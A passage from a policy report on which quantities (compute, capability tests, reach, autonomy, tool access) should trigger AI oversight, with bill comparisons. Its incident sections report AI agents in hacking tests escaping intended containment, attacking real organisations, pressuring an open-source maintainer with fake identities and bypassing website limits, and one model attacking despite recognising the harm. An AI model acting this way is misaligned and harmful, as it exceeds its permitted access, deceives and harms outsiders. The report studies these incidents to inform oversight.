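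The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores amounts. An agent that can read one customer's address counts the same as one that can read every patient's file in a hospital. The rule also assumes that the danger comes from an outsider. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents attacked a real software project. They could read and act on the open internet, but AISI had isolated them from its own systems. They arguably had only two of the three properties, so the rule would have let them run unsupervised.

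### Which tools agents use

AI agents increasingly use tools that act on the outside world, for example by sending emails. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, and found that such tools grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of them supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some could make financial transactions. The study covered only public tools, so it misses those that companies build for themselves, which may include the ones connected to their most sensitive systems.

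### Granted, left open or found

In 2026, several AI agents acted against real targets during tests meant to stay inside a simulation. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents had got online in different ways. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and OpenAI's agents had found their own way out before breaking into Hugging Face. Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

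AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker could, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

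The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28. They stopped the runs within an hour.

All seven models had internet access, but they used it very differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The numbers are small, and a faulty task description made some runs harder than AISI intended, but they suggest that the model strongly affected how likely an agent was to take the unsanctioned actions its access made possible.

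Telling an agent to stay within limits is much less effective than cutting off its access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Operators usually put such limits in their original instructions, where they might work better. Even so, a regulator should not treat a written prohibition as equivalent to removing access.

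An operator can be wrong about what its agents can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A record of Claude's permissions based on what the testers intended would therefore have been wrong.

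In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

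Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access removes the hazard to outsiders without changing the model. It also makes the tests less realistic, and AISI had allowed internet access to make its tests realistic.

### Where a permission list falls short

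An operator can read its agent's permissions from a settings page, but a regulator has to ask for them, and they can change as quickly as an approval setting. European chemical rules are based on the most a site is likely to hold. An AI rule could similarly be based on the widest access an agent had during the year, so that briefly reducing access on inspection day would not lower the agent's tier.

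Combinations of tools are harder to assess. A tool that reads customer files is fairly safe if the agent can't send anything out, and so is a tool that posts to a public website if the agent has no access to secrets. An agent with both tools can leak the files. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, too many for an inspector to study one by one. Sorting tools by what they do, as Meta's rule does, makes the job manageable.

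Operators could still get around such a rule by splitting one agent into two. Suppose the first agent reads private files and emails from strangers and writes a summary, and the second reads the summary and can send messages. Each has two of Meta's three properties if the operator treats the summary as trusted, but a command hidden in an email could pass through the summary to the second agent. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat text based on an untrusted source as untrusted too, and count agents that exchange text as one system.

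A list of permissions also can't show how much a capable agent will do with a broad one. "Internet access" covers both downloading a program and deceiving a stranger. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved. The same permission becomes more dangerous when a better model has it, which is a form of drift. Narrower permissions, such as a list of approved websites, reduce this effect but don't remove it, because an agent may find a flaw in the restriction.

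### Making access auditable

A regulator could require operators to keep dated permission records in a standard format, showing each tool, whether it can change anything, any spending cap, and who approved the connection. The Model Context Protocol already provides part of such a format, with optional labels for whether a tool only reads data, may destroy data, or interacts with the outside world. But the tool's developer fills in these labels, and the specification warns against trusting them when the developer is unknown.

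The bank or email provider an agent connects to is a better source of evidence because it has its own record of which accounts the agent can use and what it may do with them. An inspector could compare that record with the operator's, much as a cloud provider could confirm a developer's training compute.

Inspectors would also need to test the connections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who use the company's unreleased models with weaker hacking safeguards to run hacking evaluations without internet access by default, and to verify the configuration before each one. An inspector could do a simple version of this check by trying to reach an outside website from inside the agent's environment. This would catch a connection someone had left open by mistake but not an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's agents found, so the operator would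 still have to monitor the agent while it runs.

Logs show what an agent did with its access, if the agent can't edit them. AISI discovered its incident from network traffic, which its security team monitored separately from the evaluation. Logs also take a lot of work to search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, by then about seven months old, in a set of transcripts it had missed from tests with internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, but found no other cases as serious.

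Few operators could search on that scale, and a florist with a booking agent should not have to. Detailed logs also contain customers' private messages, which is a good reason not to send them all to a government office. A regulator could routinely collect only the permission records, and require logs only after an incident or for a random sample of agents. It could apply even these requirements only to agents that can take irreversible actions involving money, personal data or physical equipment, since there would be little to audit in an agent that only suggests recipes.

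## The same AI systems under each quantity

A regulator can use a permission record to help judge an agent that can make payments, but a model that anyone can download has no permissions until somebody installs it. Applying all five candidate quantities to the same systems shows that each has gaps like this. The details of these five examples are invented.

- A leading chatbot has 300 million monthly users. Its model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It can search the web but can't send or change anything.
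- A research agent runs on the same model inside the company that built it. It has 200 users, works overnight without approval and has open internet access.
- A small model with downloadable weights took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations to distil from a larger one, and it kept much of the larger model's skill at hacking.
- A biology model designs proteins for 400 laboratories. It took 5 × 10²³ operations to train and could help an expert make something dangerous.
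- A companion app has 8 million monthly users, mostly teenagers, and some of them depend on it emotionally. It runs on a small model.

All five systems need more than minimal oversight. Suppose any one of these conditions, on its own, would put a system in the higher tier: its model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, it does dangerously well on a test of hacking or biology, it has at least 45 million monthly users, it acts without a person's approval, or it can change things or send messages outside its own environment. The table shows the tier each quantity would give, with ✗ marking a wrong tier.

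| System | Training compute | Capability tests | Reach | Autonomy | Tool access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower ✗ | Lower ✗ |
| Internal research agent | Higher | Higher | Lower ✗ | Higher | Higher |
| Small downloadable model | Lower ✗ | Higher | Unknown ✗ | Unknown ✗ | Unknown ✗ |
| Biology model | Lower ✗ | Higher | Lower ✗ | Lower ✗ | Lower ✗ |
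| Companion app | Lower ✗ | Lower ✗ | Lower ✗ | Lower ✗ | Lower ✗ |

Capability tests do best, but only if there is a good test for each danger and the developer runs it honestly. A general index such as Epoch AI's would probably miss the small model, which is mediocre at most things, and it couldn't score a biology model that doesn't answer ordinary questions. The index would then be right about two of the five systems, the same as training compute at the European threshold. At the American threshold of 10²⁶, compute would be wrong about all five.

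None of the quantities catches the companion app. A threshold of 5 million users would, but it would also catch many harmless apps. The danger depends on how old the users are and how many hours they spend talking to the app, so a rule for such apps should include those criteria directly, as the British drone rules do with cameras. The app also needs different precautions from the biology model, such as age checks to protect lonely 14-year-olds instead of security for the weights.

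Every system in the table needs closer oversight, so the table can't show false alarms. Reach would also put a recipe app with 60 million users in the higher tier, and autonomy would add an agent that checks overnight whether a server is still running.

### Scores on the six tests

The next table rates each quantity on the six tests for a proxy. The ratings are judgments, and several depend on how a law defines the quantity.

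| Test | Training compute | Capability tests | Reach | Autonomy | Tool access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the hazard | Loosely | Well, where a good test exists | Only for harms that grow with users | Partly | Well, for one deployed system |
| Known before the harm | Yes, before training | After training | After release | At deployment | At deployment |
| Outsiders can verify it | Yes, with the cloud provider's records | Yes, with access to the model | Partly | Only with logs | Mostly, from banks and other providers |
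| Cheap and simple | Yes | Benchmarks are, weapons tests are not | Fairly | No | Fairly |
| Stays valid | No | Until strong models all pass | Yes, as a share of population | No, settings change | No, better models do more with the same access |
| Hard to game | Against large cuts only | No | Fairly | No | No, operators can split agents |

Autonomy and tool access are poor ways to classify a model, but they help decide which precautions a particular business needs once it connects the model to its accounts.

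### All conditions, any condition or a weighted score

The simplest way to combine quantities is to cover only systems that exceed the threshold for every one. State laws do this when they impose their heaviest duties only on developers above both a compute and a revenue threshold. Each added condition exempts more systems, both harmless and dangerous. A rule requiring all five quantities would cover none of the example systems, because the chatbot has too little autonomy and the research agent has too little reach.

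If any one quantity were enough to trigger oversight, the rule would catch even the recipe app and the agent that checks the server, and would miss only the companion app.

Suppose two filters each catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both filters to flag a model catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harmless ones. Requiring only one to flag it catches 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% of the harmless ones.

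A weighted score lets a high value on one quantity make up for a low value on another. That suits the Basel score, since a bank's size and its links to other banks both add to the damage its failure would do. It suits AI less well, because having few users doesn't make a biology model any less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. If each quantity is worth one point and the higher tier starts at three, the chatbot scores 3 and the research agent 4, but the biology model scores only 1. The regulator could make capability worth three points, but then a bad test result would be enough by itself to put a model in the higher tier, and the score would differ little from an any-one rule.

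### A cheap filter before an expensive test

The other option is the staged approach that Heim and Koessler favour, which uses an easy measurement to select models for a more demanding test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also recommends this approach, along with a mechanism for updating the threshold.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

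dangerous models passed on = 10 × 0.9 = 9

harmless models passed on = 190 × 0.2 = 38

Testers then examine those 47 models. Their test also catches 90% of dangerous models, but it wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones:

dangerous models in the higher tier = 9 × 0.9 = 8.1

harmless models in the higher tier = 38 × 0.05 = 1.9

The higher tier ends up with about ten models, eight of them dangerous. Two dangerous models escape, one at each stage.

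A regulator could add a second trigger, such as a set of inexpensive benchmarks in hacking and biology. The table assumes that the benchmarks are as accurate as the compute filter and that the two make mistakes independently.

| Which models get the expensive test | Tests needed | Dangerous models found | Harmless models in the higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Those flagged by compute | 47 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
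| Those flagged by compute or benchmarks | 78 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Those flagged by both | 16 | 7.3 | 0.4 |

If each expensive test costs $500,000, adding the benchmarks as an alternative trigger costs about $16 million more than using compute alone and finds 0.8 additional dangerous models, or roughly $19 million per additional model found. Testing every model would cost another $61 million and find only 0.09 more, or about $680 million per additional model found. On these numbers, adding the benchmarks may well be worth the money, but testing every model would be a waste.

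A second trigger helps only if it catches dangerous models that the compute filter misses. If the benchmarks missed the same dangerous model as the compute filter, the regulator would pay for about 30 extra tests and find nothing. The developer's revenue would be a poor second trigger, because a small model from a small company is likely to be below both thresholds. A biology benchmark would be much better, since it can flag a model that used very little compute.

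Better filters also can't make up for a weak test. With both triggers in place, nearly all the remaining misses come from the expensive test. If that test caught only half of the ten dangerous models, the regulator would miss about five, however good the filters were. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that don't exist yet.

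A filter set just below the last known danger could miss a model that improves suddenly, so there is also good reason to set it well below the level where anyone expects danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests give no credit for nearly right answers, but many real tasks are also all or nothing.

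### Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

The EU combines its 10²⁵ threshold with discretion, since the European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below it. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and capability evaluations
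- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

The criterion on evaluations also covers the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, so all five candidates appear in the annex. The annex sets no weights for the criteria and no minimum number that a model must meet. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after at least six months if it gives new reasons.

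The Commission could apply this power to the small downloadable model by relying on its hacking results and ignoring its low compute. The power covers only general-purpose models, whatever criteria the Commission uses, so it probably doesn't cover the biology model. It also doesn't cover the companion app if the company that runs the app just uses someone else's model.

### California's initiative 25-0034

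A proposed ballot initiative in California shows how a law might combine many numbers without giving any single one too much influence. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed a new state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". A company would have to do substantial AI research in California, control a system above a capability threshold, and meet at least two of six size tests:

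- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- more than 10²⁶ operations used to train its systems
- more than 500 employees working on AI

Requiring any two of the six tests makes the rule hard to game, because a company that wanted to stay out by limiting its size would have to fall short on at least five, and it can't easily hide its valuation, investors and staff all at once. The rule would also cover a laboratory that has raised $3 billion and spends $600 million a year on research but sells nothing. SB 53 does not count such a laboratory as large.

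The commission would define the capability threshold itself. It could use test scores, compute, autonomous operation or a mixture, but it would have to publish its methods before applying them to any company. Until it published them, a system would qualify if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, passed at least three of five kinds of professional exam, or worked autonomously on complex tasks for more than 48 hours.

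For companies already covered, certain expansions of what their systems can do would trigger a review. The initial triggers would include gaining 5 million California users within six months, operating for more than 24 hours without human approval, and being used for the first time in fields such as medical diagnosis. Reach and autonomy could therefore lead to a review, even though neither is one of the size tests.

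Some of the details are weak. One trigger is a 20% improvement on older benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A model that already scores 85% can't improve by 20%, whether that means a fifth of its score or 20 percentage points, so the trigger could not apply to it unless the commission chose newer tests. Openly released models would not count as covered systems, although a covered company would have to assess the risk before releasing the weights. The small downloadable model would probably not be covered if a start-up made it, and neither would a biology model from a laboratory with 80 employees.

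The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly through fees and penalties on the companies it regulates.

### The FRONTIER Act in July and November

Congress has considered a narrower combination in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which starts with the 10²⁶ threshold and then sorts developers by money. Both amounts in each row cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

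| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside organisation assess whether the plan is adequate |

The bill requires these totals to be recalculated every month, so a fast-growing company would enter the tier much sooner than under SB 53's yearly count. The 36-month period also makes brief spending cuts pointless. But a developer has to exceed both amounts, so a laboratory with no revenue would avoid the "large" tier even after spending $3 billion.

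A more serious problem is that the bill would let the official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online commentary, criticises this and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised version in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Jay Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. The revised bill, like two rival bills, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme and the power to block dangerous models. It would rely on independent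 organisations to do the testing and set no binding federal safety standards.

The rival SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use, so the act could cover the research agent before it started work. The act would also let a federal testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve, but Lewis's objection about uneven units would apply to that limit. Hashim and colleagues complain mainly that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

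### Safeguards and their costs

The failures seen with drones, computers, chemicals and banks have different remedies, and each remedy has a cost.

| Failure | Example outside AI | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Export limits on fast computers | Scheduled revision | Developers can't be sure which rules will apply |
| Gaming and splitting | Banks that shrink at year-end, clusters of computers | Averaging and aggregation | Delay and more record-keeping |
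| Bunching | Banks just below $10 billion | Smaller steps | More thresholds to check |
| Dangers missing from the list | Ammonium nitrate in West, Texas | Discretion to add cases | Legal uncertainty |

How often a threshold needs revision depends on how fast its meaning changes. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, a threshold will be three times too high by its next review if reviews are yearly, and nine times too high if they are every two years. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires a review at least every two years, and the California initiative at least every year, or within 90 days if models clearly surpass the current definition. Revision would be harder under a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but require a joint resolution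 of Congress to put it into effect.

Frequent revisions are hard on developers that plan training months ahead, because the threshold could fall while a model is training. The California initiative would give newly covered companies 90 days to comply. In an emergency, however, the commission could publish a new threshold that took effect the same day and lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it. Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby, as revisions did for the computer industry.

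Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, has drafted a statute with a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over 12 months and added up across similar products and affiliates. A company with 14 million users on each of two nearly identical apps could not avoid the threshold by counting them separately. But averaging delays coverage of fast-growing apps. An app that gained 5 million users every month from its launch would reach 25 million in month 5, but its 12-month average would not pass 25 million until month 11, when it had 55 million users. Adding a second threshold for any single month, set at perhaps 40 million, would shorten the delay from six months to three.

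Smaller steps reduce bunching. In the model that Alvero and colleagues used for banks, dividing a set of duties into four equally expensive steps would roughly halve how far a firm will shrink to avoid each one. It would also create four thresholds for companies to watch and regulators to enforce. For AI, the easiest duties to divide are probably those that already come in amounts, such as hours of outside testing.

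Discretion is the only one of these safeguards that can deal with a danger nobody anticipated. A July bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) relies on it almost entirely. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition includes no compute threshold, so it could cover both the biology model and the small downloadable one.

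A start-up could not calculate whether such a definition applied to it. It might spend money on lawyers, avoid useful research in biology, or release its model and hope that officials did not object. Investors would have the same problem. Courts would eventually settle some questions, but a model can be obsolete before a judge rules on it. Numerical thresholds leave some uncertainty too, as the dispute over how to count Zalando's visitors showed.

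Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by keeping a numerical threshold for most cases and using discretion only for exceptions, with published criteria and written reasons. They also need a deadline for responding to expert warnings, because without one they can set a warning aside, as OSHA did with ammonium nitrate. Requiring a regulator to accept or reject a warning within 90 days, for example, would prevent a decade-long delay, though the regulator could still make the wrong decision.
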